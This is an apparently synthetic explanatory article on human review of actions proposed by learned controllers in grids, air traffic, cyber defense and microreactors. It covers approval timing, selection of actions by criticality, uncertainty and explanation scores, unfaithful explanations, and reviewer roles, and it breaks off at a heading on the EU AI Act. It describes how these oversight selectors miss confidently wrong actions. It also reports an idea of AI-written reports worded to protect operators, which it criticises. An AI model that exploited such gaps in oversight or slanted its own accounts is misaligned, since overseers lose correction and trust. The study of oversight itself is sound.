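# Human review of explained actions by learned controllers in critical infrastructure: who reviews, and what happens after a rejection

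## Learned controllers, control rooms and the approval of explained actions

Critical infrastructure such as a power grid, railway, water network or chemical plant needs constant adjustments to valves, switches and routes as demand, weather and faults change. Trained staff and conventional software do most of this work today. A *learned controller* is software that chooses these actions by a rule it has learned from data or from practice in a simulator. One safeguard is human review, in which the controller proposes an action with an explanation of why it chose the action or what the action will do, and a person accepts or rejects the proposal.

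A few learned controllers already run real equipment. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, and the chemical company ENEOS Materials announced that an ENEOS plant would officially adopt one after it ran a distillation column for almost a year in a field test (Yokogawa, 2023). The column produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It runs continuously, and changes in temperature, feed or heat can affect both quality and energy use, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account that Yokogawa sponsored. Much of the published work on learned controllers for power grids still takes place in simulation.

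### What a control room does

A control room is where the trained staff on shift, called *operators*, monitor and control a system in real time. For electricity, the definition quoted in NERC's *Proposed Revision to the Control Center Definition* (2018) covers the facilities that host operators and the associated data centres. NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes operators' work from inside the French grid company RTE. The operators are highly trained engineers who direct power flows over the lines, fit maintenance outages into the day and keep congestion from causing a blackout. When a problem appears, they mostly think up a remedy from experience and try it in a simulator before carrying it out. They can change which lines connect to which, raise or lower generation,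 cut consumption by a few percent, or draw on batteries. The information they need is spread over dozens of screens, and Marot and colleagues argue that there is now too much of it for a person to supervise unaided.

*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, compares power grids with railways, where dispatchers change a train's speed, path or platform, and with air traffic control, where supervisors split and merge the blocks of airspace that controllers handle. In all three, the operator chooses from a very large set of possible actions, using uncertain forecasts, before a deadline. The paper defines the *last time to decide* as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. This can differ widely between two remedies for the same problem, because switching a line is quick while starting a generator can take hours.

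### From fixed rules to learned policies

Engineers can inspect how each kind of conventional controller reaches its output. The simplest kind follows fixed rules. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of simulated control problems, includes a town's water network whose default rules adjust the pumping according to the level in a tank, so anyone who can read the rules can predict what the pumps will do.

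A feedback loop measures a quantity such as temperature, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. The usual version in industry is the PID controller, which adds together corrections for the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. A constant sets the weight of each correction. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) attributes PID's continuing dominance to its simple structure, ease of implementation and reliable performance over a wide range of conditions.

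An optimiser, by contrast, uses a model of the system to search for the action that best serves a stated goal. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes one at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator. Each evening the tool calculates the power flows for the relevant switching configurations of nine substations, scores the options on objectives such as low line loading and few switching operations, and gives the operator some 20 to 30 plans to choose from for the next day. The paper lists artificial intelligence among its keywords, but the tool contains no learned rule, and an engineer can trace any recommendation back to a flow calculation and a set of weights. Reports of "AI" in control rooms often cover tools of this sort. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found tools for choosing a network's switching layout "partially developed and operational" at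 13 transmission operators, but did not count learned tools and optimisers separately.

Many learned controllers come from *reinforcement learning*, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes with four terms. The *state* s describes the system at one moment. The controller picks an *action* a, the system moves to a new state, and the controller receives a *reward* r, a number that scores the step. The *policy* π is the rule for choosing an action in each state, written π(s) = a when the same state always leads to the same action, or π(a|s) when the rule gives each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize the expected total reward. The total is usually r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less.

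*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) defines these terms for a simulated grid of 118 substations. The state includes the load on every line, the current switching layout and the condition of generators and consumers. Every five minutes the controller can switch connections at a substation, change generation or use storage. The reward depends on how far lines exceed their limits, summed over time, and training reduces this overload. The finished system combines a learned policy for switching, an optimiser for generation, and a fixed rule that keeps both idle while the grid is safe.

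In such a design, people write the reward and training produces the policy, which is hard to predict from the reward. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained one type of controller with several different rewards on a simulated 14-substation grid. With a reward based only on survival, the controller kept the grid running for an average of 7,937 out of 8,064 time steps (98.43%) at its peak. With a reward that combined several objectives, the figure was 4,484. With no control actions, the grid lasted 847 steps. Even someone who knows the exact reward cannot tell from it what the controller will do at a particular substation at a particular time.

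### Approval before action and supervision during operation

A control room can have a person oversee a learned controller in two ways. Under *approval before action*, often called human-in-the-loop, the controller proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. The proposal is an *advisory*, and the person who accepts or rejects it is the *reviewer*, who is often but not always the operator on shift. Under *supervision during operation*, often called human-on-the-loop, the controller acts by itself and a person can step in. If the person is busy elsewhere, the action goes ahead only under the second arrangement.

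Fuxjäger and colleagues built a prototype of the first arrangement around their controller. Software monitors the grid for lines about to exceed their limits. When it finds one, the controller takes under three seconds to find and rank remedies. The operator tries the candidates in a flow simulation, which also tests whether the grid would survive the loss of another component, and then confirms one for execution. The prototype ran on a simulated grid, so it demonstrates the workflow and its speed but provides no evidence of how well operators review the candidates.

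Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, automated a tool that began as decision support. Steiner describes the change in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a post on the company's site. The tool is for selecting and activating control energy, the reserve power that keeps generation and consumption in balance. Operators hardly used the advisory version, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid first brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate. Then, between January and May 2025, it put into operation an automated version that activates the energy itself while operators regularly check the results. Steiner does not specify whether the tool's rule is learned, but the episode is relevant to any advisory system, because each proposal takes time to review and reviewers will not read the proposals if that takes too long.

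Mussi and colleagues place both positions on a longer scale for air traffic, which runs from recommendations that a supervisor evaluates and adjusts, through "management by consent", to full automation that people revise only afterwards. They note that regulation increasingly requires human oversight, but that it is still unclear how far people can exercise it in practice.

### The review as a function

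Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, give the reviewer's task a formal definition. In their survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, oversight is a function with two possible values:

ρ : X × Y × Z → {accept, reject}

X is the input to the machine, Y the machine's output and Z the expertise of the human overseer. A fuller version has a fourth input, the machine's own decision function, which Punzi and colleagues usually drop because overseers often have no access to it or take no account of it. Neither version has a separate place for an explanation. With one added, and with the letters of reinforcement learning, the review of a control action becomes:

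ρ(s, a, e, k) ∈ {accept, reject}

Here s is the situation, a the proposed action, e the explanation and k the reviewer's own knowledge. The reviewer cannot examine the policy, and the explanation partly makes up for this by giving the reviewer an account of one of the policy's choices.

The term k is the reason for having a human reviewer. A controller may use very few kinds of input. Zetto and colleagues found that theirs learned fastest and most steadily when its only input was the load on each line. An operator may also know about outside factors listed by Mussi and colleagues, such as a storm, a fire risk, a protest near a substation or a major public event. Viebahn and colleagues leave the final choice of plan to the operator partly because the operator may have information that the tool lacked when it ran. Because k varies from person to person, two competent reviewers can reach different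 decisions on the same proposal.

Punzi and colleagues developed their definition for predictions, with online content moderation as the running example, and it leaves two things unspecified when applied to control. In their scheme, a reviewer who rejects a prediction substitutes a different one, and the message can wait in the meantime, but an overloaded line keeps heating. The value "reject" does not determine what the system does next, so the designers of a review have to specify that separately. The function also does not account for time. A reviewer who has not answered by the last time to decide has neither accepted nor rejected, and the system needs a rule for that case too.

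### Why the action comes with an explanation

An engineer can check a pump rule by reading it, and a PID controller by looking at its structure and three constants. Neither method works for a learned policy stored in a neural network. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a small network for a 14-substation grid, with two hidden layers of 256 artificial neurons each. The connections between those two layers alone have 65,536 numerical weights (256 × 256), and no single weight stands for anything an operator would recognise. Saulières, whose survey covers more than 250 papers, says this opacity is why a research field has developed around explaining such controllers. Some methods explain a whole policy, some a sequence of steps, and some a single action in one situation. A reviewer with an advisory on the screen mainly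 needs an explanation of the single action.

A reviewer could simulate an action instead of relying on an explanation of it. Simulation is a strong check, but it tests the action only against the forecast in the simulator. Fuxjäger and colleagues took switching plans made for one forecast and ran them under four altered ones, with wind power 10% higher or lower everywhere, or shifted by 25% between the east and west of the grid. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion. A small share did much worse than no action at all, causing overloads that the researchers call potentially disastrous. An explanation that shows which conditions an action depends on could help a reviewer recognise such a case in advance.

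Explanations also matter when someone later has to account for what happened. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

Judging an action requires different evidence from judging its explanation. Reviewers need evidence about the grid to judge whether the action will bring the line below its limit and keep the rest of the network secure. To judge the explanation, they need evidence about whether the stated reason determined the controller's choice. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it meets this condition.

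Dmitruka and Freivalds' experiment shows that an explanation can match a controller's action but not its reasons. They trained a decision tree, a readable chain of yes-or-no questions with 199 nodes, to imitate their neural network, and it picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations. They then scrambled inputs to measure how much each model relied on them. The network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, above all line 11. The tree depended mainly on the switching layout, above all on which busbar (the conductor that joins circuits inside a substation) a certain element was connected to. If a control room ran the network and displayed the tree's rule as the explanation, the operator would often see the network's action explained by a reason the network had hardly used. The measurement is less reliable when inputs vary together, as line loads and switching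 layout may well do. The study also had no human reviewers.

Dmitruka and Freivalds instead propose using the tree as the controller, so that its rule would be the true reason for every action. The tree also outperformed the network, lasting the full three simulated weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 37 for the network. Yet in one trial it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, so a faithful explanation can accompany a risky action. Simulating an action successfully does not show an operator whether its explanation is true, nor does a convincing explanation test the action. The function ρ returns a single answer for both judgments, so someone who later tries to learn from a rejection cannot tell from that answer whether the operator objected to the action, the explanation or both.

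### An invented case: the overloaded line

Suppose a transmission line is carrying 112% of its rating, the load it can bear continuously. It can tolerate this for 15 minutes, so the operator must reduce the load within that time. A line that stays overloaded heats up and expands, and automatic protection may disconnect it. The 15-minute limit is realistic. *Variable Transmission Line Ratings* (Gentle, Alam and colleagues, 2024) gives 15 to 30 minutes as the typical span of a short-term emergency rating, and NYISO, the operator of New York's grid, defines its own as covering 15 minutes or less.

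A learned controller proposes a switching action at a substation that would change which circuits share a busbar and so reroute part of the power. The proposal appears on the operator's screen with an explanation. The control room requires approval before action, and the operator is the reviewer, so the switches stay as they are until the operator accepts. If the switching takes three minutes and must finish within fifteen minutes of the clock starting, the operator must decide within the first twelve.

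## Deciding which actions wait for a person's approval

In the overloaded-line case, the switching action waits until the operator accepts it. A control room could require this approval for all of a learned controller's actions or only some. It could also let the controller act while an operator watches, or have staff check the actions afterwards. One controller may need several arrangements, because some of its actions are slow and drastic while others are small and frequent.

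### Four arrangements

Requiring approval for every action gives a reviewer the chance to stop any mistake, but it takes a great deal of time. A controller that made a proposal at every five-minute step, the interval in Fuxjäger and colleagues' simulation, would make 288 proposals a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 14 hours and 24 minutes. Planning work leaves more time for review. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reports that air traffic planners balance flights and air traffic controllers' workload up to seven days ahead, which gives them ample time to review automated recommendations. TenneT's GridOptions tool prepares its switching plans the evening before, so grid operators also have time to review them.

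If only some actions need approval, reviewers can spend their time on those where a mistake would matter most. The selection is then part of the safeguard, because nobody reviews the other actions before they take effect.

Supervision during operation protects the system only if the operator notices a problem and can correct it before harm occurs. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on nuclear process control, Bye (2026) asks, without answering, whether people can still step in after a long period of only monitoring and whether their skills will decline.

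People who review an action after it happens cannot prevent its harm, but they can find repeated errors for engineers to correct. They also have time to reconstruct what happened, whereas an operator in the control room has to decide on the spot.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match oversight to tasks in a similar way. They assign full automation to jobs that people are too slow to do, such as balancing load within milliseconds. They assign supervision to steady operation and predictive maintenance, and approval to restoring service or reconfiguring a network, where an error may cause major harm. They add a further mode, *human-in-command*, in which people set the controller's goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds. Someone has to set these under all four arrangements, because even a fully automatic controller needs limits. Sharma and Pursiainen drew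 their scheme from earlier research and safety standards, and did not test it in a control room.

The right arrangement for an action depends mostly on how fast the process moves, how easily someone can undo the action, how much harm it could do, and how far the situation differs from those in which engineers have trained and tested the controller.

| Arrangement | Speed of the process | Reversibility | Possible harm | Novelty of the situation |
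|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Slow, with few proposals | Most actions are hard to undo | Large for most actions | New controller, or unfamiliar conditions |
| Approval of selected actions | Slow enough for review of the selected actions | Hard-to-undo actions wait | Large for a minority that can be identified in advance | Mostly familiar; unusual cases wait |
| Supervision during operation | Too fast for approval, but slow enough for a person to step in | A person can undo the action before harm occurs | Moderate, within fixed limits | Familiar |
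| Review after the event | Too fast or too frequent for a person to step in | The next action can correct the last | Small for each action, or contained by a separate safety system | Familiar |

These properties can conflict. An action may need approval because it is irreversible and dangerous, but the process may be too fast for anyone to give it. Engineers then have to limit in advance what the controller can do. Bye calls this *confinement* and gives the example of a machine-learning agent used in the chemical industry to control a tank level that a PID controller could not. If such an agent has only a few inputs and outputs, engineers can test it thoroughly for that one job. A separate safety system can shut the plant down if the agent fails.

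Sharma and Pursiainen argue that an AI system may fail when events go beyond its model's assumptions, which is a reason to have a person review unfamiliar cases. They also note that stress and information overload impair people's judgement in a crisis. Sending every unfamiliar case to one operator could therefore give them the most reviews when they are least able to do them well.

### Calculating whether there is time

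A review has to leave time for a rejection. If the operator refuses the proposed action, the system still needs to carry out something else, its *fallback*, before harm occurs. The condition is

tₑ + tᵣ + t_f ≤ T

where tₑ is the time needed to generate the explanation, tᵣ the time for the review, t_f the time for the fallback to take effect, and T the time from the start of the problem until harm. If the proposed action is slower than the fallback, its duration replaces t_f, because an acceptance has to take effect in time as well.

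On the overloaded line, T is 15 minutes. Suppose the explanation takes 20 seconds to generate, the review takes 3 minutes, and the fallback, changing the output of power stations, takes 8 minutes. Together they take 11 minutes 20 seconds, leaving 3 minutes 40 seconds to spare.

The calculation also changes the operator's deadline. The operator can accept the action as late as 12 minutes after the overload begins, but rejecting it then would leave only three minutes for an eight-minute fallback. To leave enough time for the fallback, the operator has to reject the action within seven minutes (15 minus 8). If the operator has not answered by then, the system has to start the fallback or give up the chance to complete it in time.

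Now suppose the line can tolerate the overload for only 10 minutes. The explanation, review and fallback still take 11 minutes 20 seconds, so if the operator rejects the proposal, the fallback finishes 80 seconds too late. If the operator accepts it, the switching finishes in time, because the explanation, review and switching take 6 minutes 20 seconds. The operator can keep the overload within its time limit only by accepting the proposal, so requiring approval gives little protection against a bad one.

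With a 10-minute limit, designers can fix this by shortening the review to at most 1 minute 40 seconds or the fallback to at most 6 minutes 40 seconds. A forecast that warned of the overload at least 80 seconds before it began would also be enough. Designers could also start the fallback during the review and cancel it if the operator accepts the proposal, provided that starting and cancelling it does no harm. If none of these is feasible, the action is unsuitable for prior approval.

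The figures have to describe difficult cases, because if the average review takes three minutes, many will take longer. On the 15-minute line, a review can take up to 6 minutes 40 seconds and still fit.

Simultaneous problems use up the margin faster. Suppose three lines overload together, the system generates all three explanations within 20 seconds, and one operator reviews the proposals in turn. The second review ends at 6 minutes 20 seconds, and its fallback would finish at 14 minutes 20 seconds, just inside the limit. The third review ends at 9 minutes 20 seconds, and its fallback would finish at 17 minutes 20 seconds, 2 minutes 20 seconds too late. A control room that meets the condition for one proposal may fail to meet it during a larger disturbance.

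### Selecting by the cost of a mistake

The simplest way to select actions for approval is a fixed list, such as all switching at major substations. A list is easy to check, but the same switching action may be harmless at night and dangerous during the evening peak. Software can instead decide based on the current situation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a framework from AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. The running system has eight functions, including one that monitors the AI's behaviour for anomalies and one that chooses how the operator and the AI work together. The framework is conceptual, so a control room that adopts it still needs a rule for making that choice.

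One such rule uses *criticality*, the amount of reward that a controller would be likely to lose by making mistakes at this moment. Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024), in *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*, describe how to measure it. Engineers first run a simulation from the current state with the controller in charge and add up the reward. They then run it many more times, replacing the controller's next n actions with random ones before the controller resumes. The average drop in reward is the criticality:

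Cₙ(s) = E[G | controller acts throughout] − E[G | n random actions first]

Here G is the total discounted reward and E is an average over many runs. This gives the *safety margin*, the number of random actions the controller could take before it has a reasonable chance of losing more reward than the user will tolerate. A person should review the decisions with the smallest margins first.

Running these simulations during operation would usually take too long, so Woods and colleagues use a quick substitute: the difference between the reward the controller predicts from following its own policy and the worst reward it predicts after one wrong step. Before deployment, they measure both the substitute and the true criticality in many simulated situations and build a table relating the two. During operation, the software calculates the substitute and looks up the margin.

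Earlier work cited by Woods and colleagues found that, in the Atari game Beamrider, reviewing only the 5% of decisions with the lowest margins could prevent 47% of the agent's losses. This uses a reviewer's time efficiently, but the figure assumes that the reviewer catches the mistakes, and the other 53% of losses fall outside the selection. Power grids also lack the clear score and perfect simulator that a video game has.

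Criticality can be wrong in other ways. It counts only harm that the reward includes, so a switching action that wears out a breaker scores as harmless if the reward ignores wear. A learned controller's real mistakes can be systematic and repeated, so random actions may imitate them poorly. The quick substitute depends on the controller's estimates of reward. If the controller wrongly estimates that every option is safe, the gap between its estimates is small and the decision goes ahead without review.

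### Selecting by uncertainty

A second kind of rule sends an action to a person when the controller is uncertain. Engineers can measure uncertainty by how close the probabilities of the policy's top two actions are, such as 0.51 and 0.49, or by training several versions of the controller and measuring how much their estimates differ. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite Marot and others' design for a power-grid agent that alerts operators in advance when its confidence in its actions is low. The early warning helps with the time condition because it gives operators longer to understand the problem.

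When a controller gives two remedies nearly equal probabilities because both would work well, its uncertainty does not indicate danger, and review achieves little. It is more serious to skip review of a wrong action because the controller gave it a high probability. A neural network produces a probability for any input, including a situation unlike anything in its training, and that probability can be close to 1 even when the action is wrong.

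*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's confidence is useful evidence but cannot replace an independent safety check, because a learned model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never met, and its confidence shares all of its blind spots. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and their colleagues work at MSBAI, the company that built GURU and designed it around such a check. Their argument does not depend on the product, since an estimate from inside a model gives no separate evidence about what the model has missed.

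### Selecting by the quality of the explanation

A system can also score the explanation and call a person when the score is low. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes such a system for defending infrastructure networks against intruders. Its actions include collecting evidence, blocking traffic and isolating a computer. If the alarm is false, blocking traffic or isolating a computer can disrupt the service the system is meant to protect.

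The system trains two policies with the same structure and inputs but different rewards. The first earns reward mainly for stopping threats, the second for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. At each step the software measures how far the two disagree and calculates an explanation score between 0 and 1:

score = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. *Clarity* is higher when a few inputs account for most of the decision and when small changes in the inputs leave the ranking of actions unchanged. *Completeness* depends partly on how many similar situations the system has stored from training. *Confidence* is higher when the preferred action has a clear lead, when the estimate of its value is stable, and when the two policies agree. The system refers the decision to a person if the score falls below one threshold or the disagreement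 between the policies exceeds another. Zhang and colleagues also describe three score bands. A high score makes an action eligible to go ahead automatically, a middling score leads the system to collect more evidence, and a low score sends the decision to a person.

A weighted sum can hide a low component. Suppose the three weights are equal and the system meets a situation with few precedents, so completeness is only 0.3. If clarity and confidence are both 0.9, the score is still 0.7, which would pass a threshold of 0.65. A separate minimum for completeness would catch this case.

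On a public set of network traffic recorded in a laboratory, the system wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases as attacks, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detectors. When Zhang and colleagues removed the cautious second policy, the figure rose to 21.2%. They also found that explanation scores were high when the evidence was strong and the policies agreed closely, partly because the formula raises the score when the policies agree. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it cannot show whether people would make better decisions on the escalated cases. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring reviewers' decision times, overrides and workload in future.

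The paper describes the score as a gate before automatic execution, but in its algorithm the system simulates *or executes* an action before calculating the score. If the action has already been executed, escalation leads to review after the event. A control room that wants approval before action has to calculate the score first, or use only a simulation at that stage.

### When the controller is confidently wrong

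All of these selectors can miss the same error. Suppose a faulty sensor on a neighbouring line reports a load of 60% of its rating when the true load is 95%. The controller gives a probability of 0.98 to a switching action that would send more power down that line. It estimates that the line has ample spare capacity, so even its worst alternative looks safe and the criticality is low. The explanation is short and consistent, and gives the spare capacity as the reason. It may even be faithful, since the false reading did determine the choice. None of the scores triggers a review, and the action overloads a second line.

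A second policy helps little if it receives the same false reading. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their two policies may share blind spots, and suggest using a different kind of model for each. In GURU, a rules engine checks every consequential action against hard physical limits before it takes effect, and a physics model that engineers have tested against known results makes the final decision. That can catch an action that the learned model has misjudged. But if the physics model also uses the faulty sensor, it will calculate the wrong flow even if its equations are right. The check also needs another source of data, such as a measurement at the other end of the line.

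Independent checks cover only the failures someone has thought to check for, so a control room can also send reviewers a random sample of the actions its selectors let through. If one in fifty of these is unsound, engineers can estimate that about 2% of all the actions let through are unsound, which they could not learn from the escalated cases alone.

### Swissgrid's control-energy tool

Swissgrid's tool, the Optimizer, now activates control energy without waiting for approval. According to Steiner, it predicts how much energy the grid will need and always activates the cheapest offers. Operators had all the data for these decisions but often lacked the time to analyse it during a busy shift. Some also doubted the early version, asking why a machine should suddenly do better at a task they had done for decades.

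Steiner does not name the method used for forecasting or for finding the cheapest offers. Forecasting tools often learn from past data, but a search for the cheapest offers can be ordinary optimisation. The Optimizer is therefore good evidence of how a control room oversees automatic activation, but weak evidence about learned controllers.

The operators' regular checks combine supervision with review after the event. This arrangement suits the task because decisions recur constantly and a later activation can often compensate for an earlier error. An error could still be expensive, and a large one could disturb the grid's balance. Steiner reports the tool's success but gives no figures for how often operators found a mistake or stepped in, so other grid companies cannot judge from the account how well the checks work.

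### Remotely supervised microreactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed rules under which some small reactors could run with much less human involvement. The proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (NRC, 2026), was published on 1 May and would add a new Part 57 to the federal nuclear regulations. It covers reactors of a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, which could supply remote communities or military bases. An executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final version. Part 57 was still not final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule, on the use of government test data, was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order.

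The NRC's summary, *Proposed Part 57*, explains that the proposal would let companies include off-site or autonomous operation in their applications, but they would have to cover it in the reactor's safety analysis. The NRC also specifically asked for public comments on remote and autonomous operation, according to *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

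*Proposed 10 CFR Part 57*, a briefing by NRC staff (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026), sets out two entry conditions under which reactors would qualify, based on what could happen in an accident. The applicant must show that the radiation dose outside the controlled area would stay at or below 1 rem (10 millisieverts) in a broad range of the accidents the design must withstand, and the reactor may contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium in total. The reactor must also be designed so that a rise in power causes physical effects that reduce it again, and so that the core loses its leftover heat without relying on active equipment such as pumps.

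The staff then divide the reactors by whether they need operator action to stay within the dose limit. A reactor that doesn't need it is an *operator-independent facility*, and the company may train and designate its own operators under a general licence. A reactor that does is an *operator-dependent facility*, and the NRC licenses each operator individually. Even an operator-independent reactor has people in charge, and the general licence covers those who work the controls and those who monitor the plant while its power changes.

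A reactor running on fixed rules could meet the entry conditions just as well as one with a learned controller, because the conditions concern the dose, the fuel and the physical design. Grosvenor and colleagues propose learned components for a microreactor, as part of a simulation model that follows the real plant. However, they keep validated physics as the basis for safety, and several parts of the design remain research goals.

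Power Magazine reported that the proposed rules could also allow one licensed operator to oversee a fleet of reactors. The time condition would then apply to the whole fleet, because a storm or a lost communication link could affect several reactors at once. Unlike the overloaded line, which keeps heating until someone or something reduces the load, an operator-independent reactor must be designed to keep the dose within the limit even if the operator never gets to its alarm.

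## Choosing who reviews and what authority they have

For the overloaded line, the reviewer is the operator on shift, who is already watching the grid and can start another remedy if the proposal looks wrong. A second operator or the shift supervisor can also take part, an engineer can study the controller's policy away from live operation, or an auditor or regulator can examine the records afterwards. These people know different things and have different powers, so a company may need more than one of them.

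### Four possible reviewers

The table describes a typical division of duties, which varies between companies and sectors.

| Reviewer | What they know | Time available | What they can stop | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on shift | Present conditions and outside events; often little about how the controller learned its policy | Minutes, shared with other work | The proposed action | Safe operation during the shift |
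| Second operator or shift supervisor | Much the same, plus what else is happening in the control room | Minutes, less the time for a briefing | The proposed action, and often any use of the controller for the rest of the shift | The shift's decisions and workload |
| Engineer reviewing offline | The reward, the training, test results and past cases; little about today's conditions | Days or weeks | The release of a new policy, or a whole class of actions | Whether the controller is fit for use |
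| Auditor or regulator | The rules, the records and sometimes other companies' experience | Weeks or months | Nothing that has already happened; sometimes the controller's future use | An independent finding |

An operator sees the controller's proposals one at a time, and only during their own shifts. Suppose a controller makes ten proposals a day and one in a hundred contains the same kind of error. If five teams take turns in the control room, each team sees the error about once every 50 days and may think it is an isolated mistake. An engineer who reads three months of records would find about nine cases. The engineer can also run tests that take too long for a control room, such as scrambling the inputs, which Dmitruka and Freivalds did to find out which measurements their network relied on.

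A second reviewer in the control room can stop the action before it takes effect, but the extra review takes time. On the 15-minute line, two consecutive three-minute reviews leave 40 seconds of the 6 minutes 40 seconds available. If the operator also spends a minute briefing the supervisor, the fallback finishes 20 seconds too late. The two can review at the same time, but then neither is watching the rest of the grid.

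Requiring both reviewers to accept reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of unsound proposals and rejects 10% of sound ones. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 4% of the unsound proposals (0.2 × 0.2), but at least one would reject 19% of the sound ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Real reviewers read the same screen and explanation, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second reviewer will catch fewer unsound proposals than this calculation predicts.

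*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) discusses the related problem that people who see a system's output before judging a case tend to notice the facts that agree with it. One remedy is to show reviewers the output only after they have made up their own minds. A supervisor could likewise look at the state of the grid before learning what the controller proposed and what the operator thinks of it. This also takes time, so it suits planning decisions better than emergencies.

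A reviewer's other duties can also distort the review. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict and give the example of a personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and check a hiring system for unfairness. The operator on shift has a similar conflict, because accepting the switching action takes one click, while rejecting it means several minutes of extra work at a busy time and perhaps a more expensive remedy. A supervisor doesn't have to do the extra work but may have a budget to keep. An engineer who built the policy has a reason to defend it, so a company that relies on offline review should assign it to someone other than the developer.

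### Explanations for users and for auditors

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes *operational explainability*, which is for end users, from *development explainability*, which is for a system's designers and auditors. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports both this distinction and EASA's general definition, which requires an explanation to have the right level of detail and come at the right time. The same explanation can therefore meet the definition for one reader but not for another.

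For the overloaded line, the operator needs to know how far the switching would reduce the load, which other lines would carry more, and what the controller has assumed about the next hour. An engineer would want to know which inputs determined the choice and how the same policy behaves in thousands of other situations. An auditor also needs to know which version of the policy was running and what the operator saw before deciding. If a company builds one explanation for all three, it may be too long and technical for an operator with twelve minutes to decide, or too short for the auditor.

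Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries about when they would want an explanation of an AI system's advice. The controllers had an average of 7.8 years' experience, and three also trained others. Each video interview took between two and three and a half hours. The controllers imagined managing a busy sector at peak traffic when an AI system detected a conflict between two aircraft and advised turning one and changing the other's altitude. The researchers then went through 11 reasons someone might want an explanation, in a different random order for each controller. For each reason, they asked whether the controller would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation.

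All eight participants needed an explanation for writing a report, and seven needed one for justifying the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one when the system gave different advice for two conflicts that looked alike, and six when they were trying to learn from the system. Only four wanted one when they disagreed with the advice. One participant said an explanation was mostly unnecessary after rejecting advice, while another thought it could completely change their decision. When the advice matched their own assessment, all eight would accept it and seven did not need an explanation. The eighth wanted one available on demand, for when there was time to read it.

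The most consistent demand was therefore for explanations that other people would read, though the participants did not regard that paperwork as central to their job. When they ranked the 11 reasons by importance, ensuring safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5, and reports and communication came last, with 9.25 and 9.5. One participant called such tasks more suitable for managers. With only eight people, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = 0.098).

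Some participants also saw the report as a way to defend themselves. Two suggested that an AI system could word it to protect them, although two also wanted it to include their own point of view. An auditor cannot rely on an account written for self-protection, because the auditor needs to know what determined the controller's choice and what the reviewer knew at the time. A control room can keep the two separate by storing the original explanation unchanged and having reviewers give their reasons in their own words.

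The answers about agreement matter most for false acceptances. In the faulty-sensor case, the controller relies on a false reading that shows plenty of spare capacity on a neighbouring line. An operator who looks at the same reading will believe it too, agree with the proposal and see no need for an explanation. But the explanation would have shown that the proposal depended on the spare capacity, which might have prompted the operator to check the reading. If a control room shows explanations only on request, operators will often not see them when they and the controller make the same mistake. One solution is to have an engineer later read the explanations for a sample of accepted actions.

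These interviews indicate what air traffic controllers expect to want, which may differ from what they would use in live traffic. The participants did not work with a real system, and nobody measured whether an explanation improved a decision. Some questions may also have been leading, since a person who has to document an action "and its rationale" needs a rationale. Even if the eight had been a random sample, a unanimous answer would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with as few as 63% of all air traffic controllers agreeing. For seven out of eight, the lower limit is 47%. Grid operators may answer differently, because they can often test a remedy in a simulator before deciding.

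### What the EU AI Act will require

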